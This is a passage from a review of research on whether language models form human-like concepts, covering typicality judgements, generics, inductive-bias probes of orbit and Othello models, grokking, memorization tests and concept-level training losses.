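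Low correlations partly reflect near-ties in the human data. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) used narrow categories in Italian and compared models' sentence probabilities for the members that came to people's minds most and least readily. The models did about 30% better on average when those two members differed a lot in how readily they came to mind than when they differed little. If people hardly distinguish two members, a model that puts them in the wrong order makes only a small mistake.

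Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, had GPT-4o-mini rate how typical members of eight categories were, on a scale from 1 to 10. They compared its ratings with how often people had named each item when listing members of the category. The average correlation was 0.69 in English and 0.74 in French, but 0.46 in German, 0.44 in Spanish and 0.17 in Portuguese. The Portuguese data came from children, which may explain the low correlation. For comparison, the lists from English and French speakers correlated with each other at 0.71, counting only items that appeared in all five languages.

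These results are much closer to human judgements than the embeddings of most next-token models were:

| How researchers measured typicality | Model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness of input embeddings | Most next-token models | Below about 0.15 |
| Closeness of input embeddings | BERT-large | 0.25 to 0.38 |
| Closeness of embeddings | Word2Vec | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Probabilities of sentences | Large GPT-2 and RoBERTa | Up to about 0.40 |
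| Ratings on request, in English | GPT-4o-mini | 0.69 |

The rows differ in their items and models, so the comparison is rough. The prompt for GPT-4o-mini also explained typicality and gave the robin and the penguin as examples, both of which are common in psychology texts. A model could have picked up a few such ratings from discussions of typicality, but this is less likely to explain good results across hundreds of sports, animals and musical instruments. Models can also judge typicality outside everyday categories. *Uncovering the Semantics of Concepts Using GPT-4* reports that GPT-4's ratings of how typical books are of their genres, and tweets of a political party, matched human judgements as well as the best methods that required special training.

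Internal representations can also match human judgements much better than these embedding results suggest. *From Tokens to Thoughts* measures only how close an item is to its category's name. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) derived representations from a language model and used them to rate things on scales, such as animals by speed. The correlation with human ratings was above 0.5 for 48 of the 52 pairs of category and scale, with a median of 0.817. Scales such as speed don't measure typicality, but the result shows that a model's internal states can contain graded information about the members of a category.

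### True in principle or merely frequent

People also distinguish properties that belong to a kind from those its members merely tend to have. "Airplanes have wings" and "airplanes have passengers" are both generally true, but having wings is part of being an airplane, while an airplane without passengers is not defective. Some psychologists, notably Sandeep Prasada, have argued that people can't learn this distinction by association. The two sentences have the same grammatical form, so their structure doesn't mark the difference. If the argument is right, a system that learned only by predicting text should not be able to draw the distinction.

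Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026; first presented in 2024) tested this with 208 statements in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*. They had 84 people rate how true the statements were, from −3 to +3, in a plain version and in a version that began, for example, "Because they are airplanes".

| Statement | Plain version | "Because they are airplanes" |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes have wings | 2.9 | 2.6 |
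| Airplanes have passengers | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Properties that are true in principle also tend to be more common, so a system could seem to distinguish them from other properties while only tracking frequency. The researchers therefore asked people to estimate how common each property was. After allowing for these estimates, they found that people's ratings still separated the two kinds of property.

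In BERT, GPT-2 and four other early models, researchers measured how close the embedding of a kind, such as "airplanes", was to that of a property, such as "have wings". The embeddings were closer for properties that are true in principle than for other properties, but this difference largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for how common the property was. They also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for ratings, using the same wording as they had with people. The difference between the two kinds of property was barely significant in GPT-3.5's ratings (p = 0.04) but clear in GPT-4's (p < 0.00001).

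Hu and colleagues conclude that a system can in principle learn the distinction from language alone. Their result counts against the claim that no associative learner could represent it. But GPT-4 also learned from images and from post-training, so it doesn't establish that text was enough. The contrast with the older models is also less clear than it looks, because the researchers measured those models differently. They used the closeness between phrases such as "airplanes" and "have passengers", which is a single number and has no equivalent of adding "because they are airplanes". Only the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was measured the same way for both models.

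### Twelve newer models

*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) describes a harder test. A generic is a statement about a kind, such as "Ducks lay eggs". Laying eggs is characteristic of ducks, even though males and young ducks don't do it. Most cars have radios, but a radio isn't part of what it is to be a car. People judge properties like laying eggs to be slightly less common than properties like having a radio (69% against 74% on average), so a model that relied on frequency would wrongly treat properties like having a radio as the more characteristic ones.

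Abassy's team explained the distinction to twelve models and asked them to rate how characteristic each property was. Seven rated properties like laying eggs as more characteristic than properties like having radios, even after the researchers allowed for each model's estimates of how common the properties were. The difference wasn't statistically significant in the other five, but with only twelve statements of each sort, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

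Size alone did not determine which models passed. Mistral-7B did, while Llama-3.1-70B, which is ten times larger, did not. The two models that reason before answering, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, showed the largest differences, more than 3 points on a scale from −3 to +3. GPT-4's success in the earlier study was therefore not an isolated result, and models with as few as 7 billion weights can draw the distinction when the question includes an explanation of it. However, all twelve models had been through post-training.

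Abassy and colleagues also examined when models accept a generic at all. People accept "Lions have manes" but reject "Lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. Earlier researchers had fitted a formula to people's judgements of statements like these:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

A is how acceptable people find the statement, from −3 to +3, and P is how common they think the property is, from 0 to 100. C is how strongly the property points to this kind rather than similar ones, also from −3 to +3. If people think 10% of a kind has a property, the formula gives about −2.5, a firm rejection, when C is −1, and about 0.7 when C is 2. If they think 90% has it, the same change in C raises A only from about 1.5 to 2.3. Distinctiveness therefore matters most for rare properties, which is why people accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria".

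The models' judgements mostly followed this pattern. Abassy's team estimated the effect of the last term, P × C, in four ways for each of the twelve models. The effect had the same sign as in people in 43 of the 48 estimates. Only 14 estimates were statistically significant, and all of those had the same sign as in people. Models also favoured characteristic properties, but they gave no extra weight to striking or dangerous ones. On a common account of human judgement, people give such properties extra weight, although later evidence suggests that danger affects their judgements only in some cases.

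The models' responses depended most on whether they rated a statement as factually accurate. For example, they agreed that most engineers are male but rated "Engineers are male" as inaccurate. People also reject "Engineers are male" more than the formula predicts, though less sharply than the models do. Post-training may partly explain the models' rejection, since developers try to keep assistants from endorsing stereotypes.

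To check whether models use these distinctions, the researchers changed the internal states of six smaller models as the models judged generics. Moving a state in the direction associated with more characteristic properties raised the model's acceptability rating by 0.18 to 1.52 points, while moving it in a random direction changed the rating by at most 0.11. When the researchers kept the change within the range of real differences between statements, the effect was only 0 to 0.40 points. This suggests that most of these models use the information, but that it usually affects their answers only modestly.

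### All bears, bears and some bears

A generic also affects what people infer about a new case. Children of four and older who are told that all bears have an unfamiliar property are very likely to think that a particular bear has it. They are less sure if told that "bears" have it, and least sure if told that "some bears" do. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) repeats this experiment with models that take both images and text, using made-up properties, such as being "daxable", so that the models can't rely on stored facts.

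Ten models were first tested on whether they could recognise the animals and objects in the pictures and understood "all" and "some". Only two versions of Qwen3-VL passed reliably, and both showed the same order as people, with or without a picture. Both models made weaker inferences from generics about objects than from generics about animals. People use generics mostly for animals, but nobody had run the experiment with objects on people, so it isn't clear whether people would show the same difference.

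The researchers then added sentences that expressed the same three meanings with "every bear", "a bear" and "certain bears". In the middle layers of the larger model, the internal states for "every bear" were close to those for "all bears", and those for "certain bears" were close to those for "some bears", while the states for phrases with different meanings were further apart. This is evidence against the idea that training on exact tokens ties a model to exact wording, though both models were post-trained assistants. The researchers didn't change these states to see whether the inferences changed too, so the models may rely on something else when they answer.

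### Embeddings against answers

Models often seem to organise concepts differently from people when researchers compare embeddings, but fairly similarly when researchers question the models directly. If both methods measured the same thing, a model's embeddings should agree closely with its answers.

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, tested whether words that are similar in a model's responses are also similar in its internal states. They gave eight post-trained models two tasks using 5,000 common nouns. In one, the model saw a word and picked the two most closely related words from 16 candidates. In the other, it named any five words that it associated with the given word. Two words counted as similar if they led to similar responses. The correlation between these similarities and the internal ones averaged 0.43 for the forced choices and 0.18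 for the free associations. Even the forced choices therefore accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in internal similarity.

Some of this is a problem with the measurements. Free associations are scattered over so many words that two related nouns may share few responses. A model's embeddings also tend to point in roughly the same direction, which can make unrelated words look alike. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the average embedding, as Schiekiera and colleagues did. Their correlation with forced choices also depended on context. It was 0.35 when they averaged a word's internal states over 50 ordinary sentences, but 0.46 when they took the state from the task instructions. A low score from embeddings may therefore result from the researchers' choice of context.

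Abassy and colleagues' study of generics gives a rough idea of how much of the disagreement between models and people comes from the measure. Six models' written ratings of the statements correlated with people's ratings at 0.51 to 0.84, but the probabilities that the same models gave to the statements correlated with people's ratings at only 0.39 to 0.46. Using written ratings instead of probabilities raised the correlation by 0.27 on average. Probabilities had measured models' knowledge of grammar better than written judgements did, but there researchers compared sentences that differed in a single word. Generics about ducks and cars differ in almost every word, so their probabilities also reflect how common the words are.

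In Hu and colleagues' study, models' judgements of individual statements correlated with people's at 0.21 to 0.28 for BERT-type models, 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and 0.61 for GPT-4. GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 came from a better model, since both were scored on the same measure. The larger gain from the BERT-type models to GPT-3.5 came from a change in both the model and the measure.

For typicality, the gap between most next-token models' embeddings and GPT-4o-mini's English ratings is a little over 0.5. If changing the measure matters about as much here as it did for generics, it would explain roughly half the gap. This is only a guess, because sentence probabilities aren't embeddings and GPT-4o-mini was also trained differently from the other models.

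Models' answers to questions are the fairer comparison with people, since psychologists also collected the human data by asking questions. But these answers are less informative about pre-training, because the models that answer well have nearly always had post-training. For typicality, the most direct evidence from pre-training alone is still the modest correlations from embeddings and base models such as GPT-2. The evidence that pre-training produces category boundaries is stronger, since OLMo acquired them from next-token prediction alone.

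## Whether training finds the rule behind the data

A model could group planets and stars as people do without having found the law that governs how they move. When a simple rule produces the data, a good predictor may have found that rule, or it may combine shortcuts that work in most of the cases it is given. The easiest way to tell which is to test it on a new task. Kepler predicted the positions of planets accurately from the shapes of their orbits, but explaining those shapes and calculating the forces required Newton's laws.

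### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a model's inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to adopt when a few examples fit many rules. A physicist who sees a few measurements of an unfamiliar quantity in a solar system will try to explain them by masses, distances and speeds. If a model has learned Newton's laws in pre-training, it should extrapolate from new examples using those same quantities.

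To use the test, researchers first have to propose a rule, which assigns a state to every input. In the board game Othello, for example, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. The test then has four steps:

1. Make a small set of examples whose answers depend only on the state. One can label each board 0 or 1 at random, so that all lists of moves leading to the same board get the same label.
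2. Fine-tune a copy of the pre-trained model on these examples.
3. Record the copy's answers for inputs it hasn't seen.
4. Repeat with new labels. Vafa and colleagues did this 100 times.

No single answer is correct for an unseen board, so the researchers look at the pattern of answers across all the tasks. If φ(x) is the state behind input x, and m(x) is the model's answer after fine-tuning on one task, the two measures are

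respecting states = P(m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′))

distinguishing states = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

For example, suppose a marker starts at position 1 on a line and moves right (R) or left (L). Two of the lists of moves below end at position 2, and two end at position 3. The table shows a model's answers after fine-tuning on each of four tasks.

| Task | R (ends at 2) | RRL (ends at 2) | RR (ends at 3) | RLRR (ends at 3) |
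|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The answers agree in six of the eight comparisons between lists that end at the same position, so the model scores 6/8 = 0.75 for respecting states. They agree in eight of the 16 comparisons between lists that end at different positions, so the model scores 1 − 8/16 = 0.5 for distinguishing states. A score of 0.5 is as good as one can expect here, because random labels give two positions the same answer half the time.

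Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The model in the example would score (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5 for respecting states and 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 for distinguishing them. Neither score is enough alone, because a model that always gives the same answer respects every state but distinguishes none, and a model that guesses does the opposite.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

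For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and wrote out the planets' positions as sequences of tokens, 20 billion in all. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token. It predicted very well for solar systems it had never seen. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

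The researchers then gave the transformer 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar states.

They also tested it directly on Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. After fine-tuning on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, the transformer predicted the other forces poorly. The team then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find what law its predictions followed. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws. One of them was

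F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which leaves out distance altogether. A simple learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law for all five samples.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the transformer could hardly have inferred m₁ from positions, while the simple learner was given it. But this can't explain the whole failure. In the test on our solar system, the team scaled the forces so that the masses made no difference, and the predictions were still poor. A transformer trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses also failed to produce Newton's law.

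Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each prompt, they gave a planet's position at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them, without identifying those ten values as forces. Most of the models' force predictions for the other times were poor. All three models can state Newton's law, so their difficulty was in recognising that it applied or in doing the calculation.

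### Lattice and Othello

The team ran the same probe on Othello and on a longer version of the marker example, which they call a lattice. The pre-trained models' top choice was a legal move every time on a lattice with five positions, and at least 99% of the time in Othello. Their inductive biases were much weaker:

| Model | Lattice: respecting | Lattice: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
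|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no pre-training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pre-trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, pre-trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

An LSTM did much better than the transformer on the lattice, although both had learned by next-token prediction from the same data. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads one token at a time and updates a running summary, which suits tracking a position. In Othello, pre-training didn't make the transformer better at respecting states, and made it worse at distinguishing them.

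Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models were grouping boards by which moves were legal. The pre-trained transformer scored 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 at distinguishing different boards with the same legal moves. When the team fine-tuned another type of network to write out the whole board, the network made mistakes, but its incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones.

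This result and the earlier experiments on Othello-GPT can both be true, though they seem to conflict. In those experiments, researchers read the board from the model's internal activity and changed its moves by changing that record. Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones a turn later, so a model that almost always plays legally must be able to distinguish them. The probe tests whether the model relies on the board when it learns something new, and a model can have a record of the board without using it that way.

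The probe may also understate what these models learned. Its Othello inputs were reorderings of the same few opening moves, so many of the boards must have been alike. A model that treats similar boards similarly scores lower on distinguishing states, even if it represents each one accurately. Pre-training had evidently taught the transformer a lot about the board. On a larger task, identifying which colour has more discs, the pre-trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% without pre-training.

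### Whether fine-tuning damages what it tests

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a poor result could be due to the test. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* and argue that the test was responsible for the poor result. They left a pre-trained transformer unchanged and trained only a linear readout to predict the force from its internal activity. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the range of the pre-training data, the readout's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. A linear readout from the raw positions reached only 0.45, so much of the accuracy depended on the transformer's processing of those positions.

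They trace the damage to the fine-tuning examples, in which the sun always had the same mass. Fine-tuning on such narrow data weakened the model's information about speed and distance but left its information about mass intact.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. One network predicted a simulated supernova badly, and before fine-tuning, a readout from its activity had a correlation of about 0.2 with the true energy. Afterward the correlation was 0.71, because fine-tuning had taught the network the task.

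These results weaken the claim that the orbit model contained nothing like Newtonian force. They don't show that the model used force to predict orbits, since a readout can detect information that a model doesn't use in its predictions. The original finding also partly holds, because when the model had to learn about force from examples, it didn't build on whatever it had already learned.

### Kepler's solution and Newton's

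Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why the transformer had failed and made three changes to it.

Liu and colleagues first addressed how positions were turned into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started each bin with a random embedding, so the embeddings of neighbouring positions were initially no more alike than those of distant ones. The transformer had to learn a map of space from scratch, and the map was still poor after training. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A model that can't tell how far a planet is from the sun can't calculate 1/r², so Liu and colleagues gave the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

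This let small errors in the predicted positions build up until planets fell into the sun or flew away. To counter this, the team added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to cope with imperfect ones. The model then predicted orbits better than the best version that used tokens.

The third change limited how much of the past the model could see. According to Newton's laws, if Δt is a short time between observations, then

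next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

A model that sees only the last two positions therefore only has to work out the acceleration, which comes from the force. With 100 positions, a model can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve, as Kepler did.

Liu and colleagues used linear readouts to check which quantities the models represented. The table shows the share of each quantity's variation that the best readout explained.

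| Positions the model could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

Both models had the same objective and the same kind of data, so learning to predict didn't by itself determine which solution they learned. The Keplerian model predicted better, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training that rewards only accurate prediction would therefore favour Kepler's solution wherever the model is given a long history. An ellipse is a compact rule that works for new planets, so Kepler's solution isn't memorisation, but it doesn't lead to the force.

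The readout of Internò and colleagues had a correlation of 0.91, which means it explained about 83% of the variation. Liu and colleagues' Keplerian model reached about 90% in the table, although on an easier test. A readout of this quality therefore doesn't show that a model has found Newton's solution.

The same remedy would be hard to apply to language models. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they already knew what Newton's laws require. Their simulated suns also all had the same mass. If the mass had varied, as it did in the original experiment, the model could not have inferred it from two positions and would have needed a longer history. Most text depends on much more than the last two words. The experiment is good evidence that a transformer can find a law by learning to predict, but only when the design rules out an easier method.

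Systems other than sequence predictors can also perform well without an accurate model of the world. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied agents that control simulated objects, such as a cart with a pole to balance. These agents contain a component meant to predict what each action will do. Some agents did well even though this component's predictions went wrong within a few steps. One agent also had parts that had learned to estimate rewards and choose actions. When the researchers removed those parts and made the agent plan with the predictions alone, the versions that had learned from images did much worse on two of the three tasks.

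### Grokking

A network can change its method late in training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of arithmetic-like operations. Some networks fitted their training examples perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones, then much later got the new ones right too. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the discovery was partly luck, because a researcher had forgotten to stop a training run before going on holiday.

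The standard case is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number such as 113. For example, 70 + 60 = 130, which leaves 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes a set-up in which the network trains on about 3,830 of them and is tested on the other 8,939.

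Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network does after the switch. It treats each number as a turn around a circle. If a full circle is 113 steps, then 70 is a turn of about 223.0 degrees and 60 is a turn of about 191.2 degrees. Together they make 414.2 degrees, which is one full circle and 54.2 degrees more, or 17 steps. The network combines the turns with rules from trigonometry such as

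cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Nobody had given it this method, which works for every pair.

Nanda and colleagues found that the change inside the network was gradual, although the switch looks sudden from outside. The network first memorised the examples, then slowly built the general method while the memorised answers were still in place, and finally removed those answers. Beckmann and Queloz add that networks usually become simpler during this change, meaning that a shorter description can specify them. They treat it as a sign of principled understanding, in which one rule replaces many separate facts.

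### Grokking in pre-training

It isn't obvious that anything similar happens when developers pre-train a language model. The small networks go through the same few thousand examples many times, whereas a language model sees most of its text only once or a few times.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open model with seven billion weights, using ten copies saved during its pre-training. They counted a passage as memorised once the model's loss on it fell and stayed low. Scores on tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised enough related text, and the delay was longer for harder material. The change from memorising to generalising happened at different times for different kinds of data. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and after the loss had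 levelled off, the routes for different passages overlapped more. Li, Fan and Zhou interpret this as a move from separate solutions to shared ones.

This evidence has several problems. A low loss doesn't prove memorisation, because a model can predict an easy passage accurately without having seen it. The researchers also grouped test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, which builds a jump into each group's scores. This doesn't explain why the jumps came so late. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that each copy received some fine-tuning before the tests, so the improvement may not be due to pre-training alone.

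Muckatira and colleagues avoided this problem by pre-training small models, with 35 to 130 million weights, and testing them without fine-tuning. The models had to give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" over "Raymond is selling this sketches". The team searched the training text for the phrase that mattered in each example, such as "this sketch" or "this sketches". For five kinds of grammar, the models reached 80% accuracy sooner on examples with phrases they had seen in training than on examples with new phrases. The delay was usually a few hundred training steps out of 2,000. There was no such delay when the team divided the examples at random.

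These results fit the idea that models learn particular phrases first and the pattern later. But phrases that appear in the training text probably also contain more common words, and a model may learn common words earlier. The team also chose the five kinds of grammar from 67 sets of examples, after excluding those the models learned too early or never learned well enough. A sixth set passed these filters but showed no delay.

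Long training does not always lead to a general method either. The models in *Too Big to Think* (2025) got about 98% of familiar kinds of addition and subtraction right, but 0% of the held-out problems that combined 5 and 7, however long training continued. The paper attributes this to spare capacity, which can let a network keep memorising indefinitely. The evidence that large models grok during pre-training is therefore suggestive but weak. The strongest evidence of grokking is for grammar in very small models.

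### Remembering a fact without its roles

In *Memorization ≠ Understanding*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that memorise a description of a situation can also tell who plays which part in it, an ability they call scenario cognition. They invented 500 facts, such as "Film director Paxton presented a new movie concept to producer Helen and actor Blake", and wrote ten versions of each. They fine-tuned ten models, with half a billion to 14 billion weights, to complete these sentences from their opening words. Then they gave the models new sentences that described a role and asked them to fill in the name at the end. For example, a sentence describing the director who had pitched this film to Helen and Blake should end with "Paxton".

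The models reproduced 76% to 87% of the memorised completions exactly, but got only 10% to 24% of the names right. Some of the errors could have come from the unfamiliar format, so the team also trained the models on 30% of the questions. The models still got only 16% to 31% of the remaining questions right.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the models remember text without understanding it. A narrower explanation is that the models learned the facts in one direction. In the training sentence above, "Film director Paxton presented" is the prompt, and the model is trained only to produce the rest. It is therefore trained to go from Paxton to the film, while the question requires it to go from the film to Paxton. Earlier research found that models trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions about "B is A". Ma and colleagues reply that the roles appear in no fixed order across their ten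 versions. This reduces the problem but may not remove it.

They also tested whether a model's internal states link each role to the right name, and their probes failed to find the links. Their main probe could hardly have found them. It was a linear classifier that took the state for the role, e, and the state for the name, a, side by side, so its score had the form

score = w₁ · e + w₂ · a + b

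This adds a number for the role to a number for the name, so the result can't depend on whether the two belong together. The team reports that more flexible probes support the same conclusion.

The study clearly shows that models can recite a sentence without being able to use what it says. It is weaker evidence about pre-training, because the models learned these facts from five rounds of fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences. In pre-training, a model usually meets an important fact in many documents that describe it in different ways.

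### New proofs and unfamiliar games

AI systems have since solved problems whose answers they could not have memorized. In October 2026, an internal Claude model found a method that solves the logic problem 3-SAT in less than exponential time, which Anthropic published in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. OpenAI's AI independently refuted the hypothesis that no such method exists, and Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* describes how other researchers found simpler proofs within days. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* reports that in the same month its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991. Both of OpenAI's proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

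The 3-SAT result is especially informative because it contradicts the most common statements in the training text. Many papers had assumed that 3-SAT needs exponential time, so a system that only repeated what people tend to write would have said that the method was impossible. The systems surely used known techniques, as mathematicians do, but to combine them into a valid proof they had to follow what the techniques imply, not just how people write about them.

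In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored below 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard software, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A high score doesn't prove that the system found the intended rules, since Beger and colleagues found that correct solutions to simpler puzzles sometimes rested on wrong rules. But a player in ARC-AGI-3 has to act on its idea of the rules repeatedly, so a wrong idea is more likely to lead to failure.

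Memorised answers can't explain these successes, but it is much harder to tell how much pre-training contributed to them. Developers had also trained the systems extensively with reinforcement learning, and the systems reasoned at length before they answered. The systems can also make many attempts at a problem. In September 2026 Live Science reported, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, that about 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Failed attempts can be discarded with a proof checker, so one published proof doesn't show how reliably a system uses the concepts in it.

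Experiments on smaller models suggest that the gains from reinforcement learning depend on the training that comes before it. Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained transformers to solve Rubik's Cubes. The models that were also trained to predict the state of the cube represented it more accurately and gained more from reinforcement learning, especially on harder cubes. If language models are similar, reinforcement learning can improve a base model more when it already represents what a problem is about. But these models were trained directly to predict the cube's state, which doesn't happen in ordinary next-token prediction.

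## Whether a different training objective gives better concepts

Several teams have trained models to predict what they call concepts, alongside the next token or instead of it, and have reported better models. The teams define concepts differently. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani define a concept as a set of words that can replace each other in a particular sentence. In Meta's Large Concept Model it is a whole sentence, and in ConceptLM and NCP-ArchPreview, two models from Shanghai, it is a learned code for a run of four tokens. The set of words comes closest to a reusable representation of a kind, property or rule, but a list of synonyms doesn't support inferences or cover new cases. A model could therefore get much better at predicting any of these targets without having better concepts.

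*Conceptizer* traces the idea of predicting groups of words to language models from 1992 that predicted a word by first predicting its class. In 2020, SenseBERT was trained to predict both a hidden word and which of 45 broad WordNet categories it belonged to.

### Rewarding a set of words

Zhang and colleagues keep the ordinary loss for most tokens. They change it for nouns, verbs and adjectives that consist of a single token, which make up about 24% of the text. For each of these words they collect the alternatives that would fit the sentence, and calculate

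concept loss = −ln (total probability of all the words in the set)

Suppose a model gives "placed" a probability of 0.20, "put" 0.15 and "attached" 0.10 in the sentence about where a sticker can go. If the actual word is "placed", the ordinary loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. The concept loss adds the three probabilities first, so it is −ln 0.45, or about 0.80.

The two losses also change the model differently. The ordinary loss pushes the score of "placed" up by 0.80 and pushes "put" and "attached" down by 0.15 and 0.10. The concept loss pushes all three up, by about 0.24, 0.18 and 0.12, and pushes down only the words outside the set. A weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each loss counts:

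total loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × concept loss

Strictly, the concept loss only permits a model to spread its probability over several wordings, although Zhang and colleagues say that it encourages this. A model that gave "placed" a probability of 0.45 and the other two words zero would have the same concept loss of 0.80. With λ = 1, the setting used for their main results, the loss at these words doesn't depend on how the model divides its probability within the set.

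The sets of synonyms come from the model itself. In one version of the method, the researchers took the model's 100 most likely next tokens and kept up to ten whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 to the original word's. In the other, the assistant version of the same model chose the synonyms from those 100 tokens. The first version can therefore group "put" with "placed" only if the base model represents them as similar before the new training begins. The concept loss can strengthen such a grouping, but next-token prediction had already produced it.

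### Agreement with human judgements

Zhang and colleagues applied this training to nine base models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, with 1 to 8 billion weights each. They used 8,000 passages of up to 256 tokens, at most about 2 million tokens in total, and went through them five times. Each run took between half an hour and two hours on one graphics card. Two million tokens is less than a millionth of a corpus like Dolma, so the experiment shows what a little extra training does to a finished base model, but not what would happen if developers used the concept loss from the start of pre-training.

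The team compared the results with several controls:

- the base model with no further training
- the same model after ordinary next-token training on the same passages
- models trained with the concept loss on random sets of words
- models trained with the ordinary loss on extra copies of the passages, with synonyms in place of the original words
- models trained with the ordinary loss, but with five times the weight on nouns, verbs and adjectives

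The main test used nine collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The researchers averaged a model's last-layer states over each sentence, measured how close the two averages in each pair were, and compared the resulting ranking of the pairs with the human ranking. The table gives the rank correlations, multiplied by 100, for four of the models. The last column gives the correlations after the researchers trained each of these models further by another method.

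| Model | Base | Ordinary loss | Random sets | Concept loss | All four after contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 53.3 | 54.2 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 80.5 |
| Llama 8B | 52.5 | 52.5 | 48.6 | 52.9 | 82.2 to 82.4 |
| Qwen 1.7B | 42.5 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 48.5 | 79.2 to 80.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 48.6 | 49.0 | 45.5 | 50.4 | 79.8 to 80.5 |

In these runs, the concept loss did better than the ordinary loss in all nine models, by 0.45 to 4.3 points and about 1.6 on average. The improvement depended on real synonyms, because training with random sets of words made most models worse than they were before. Giving extra weight to content words didn't produce the improvement. Models trained that way predicted content words better than the concept-trained models did, but their similarity scores matched human judgements less closely. This is good evidence that rewarding groups of synonyms brings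 a model's representations slightly closer to human judgements.

Contrastive training had a far larger effect. It used 50,000 examples, each with a sentence, one that follows from it and one that contradicts it, and it moved the representations of the first two closer together and the third further away. Afterwards the versions differed by at most about a point. Even the Qwen model that had fallen to 18.9 after training on random sets with λ = 1 recovered to 79.9. Contrastive training adds information from labelled examples, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to the concept loss. Still, 50,000 examples seem too few to teach a model what most sentences mean. More likely, next-token prediction had already supplied most of the information, and the average of the last layer was a poor place to look for it.

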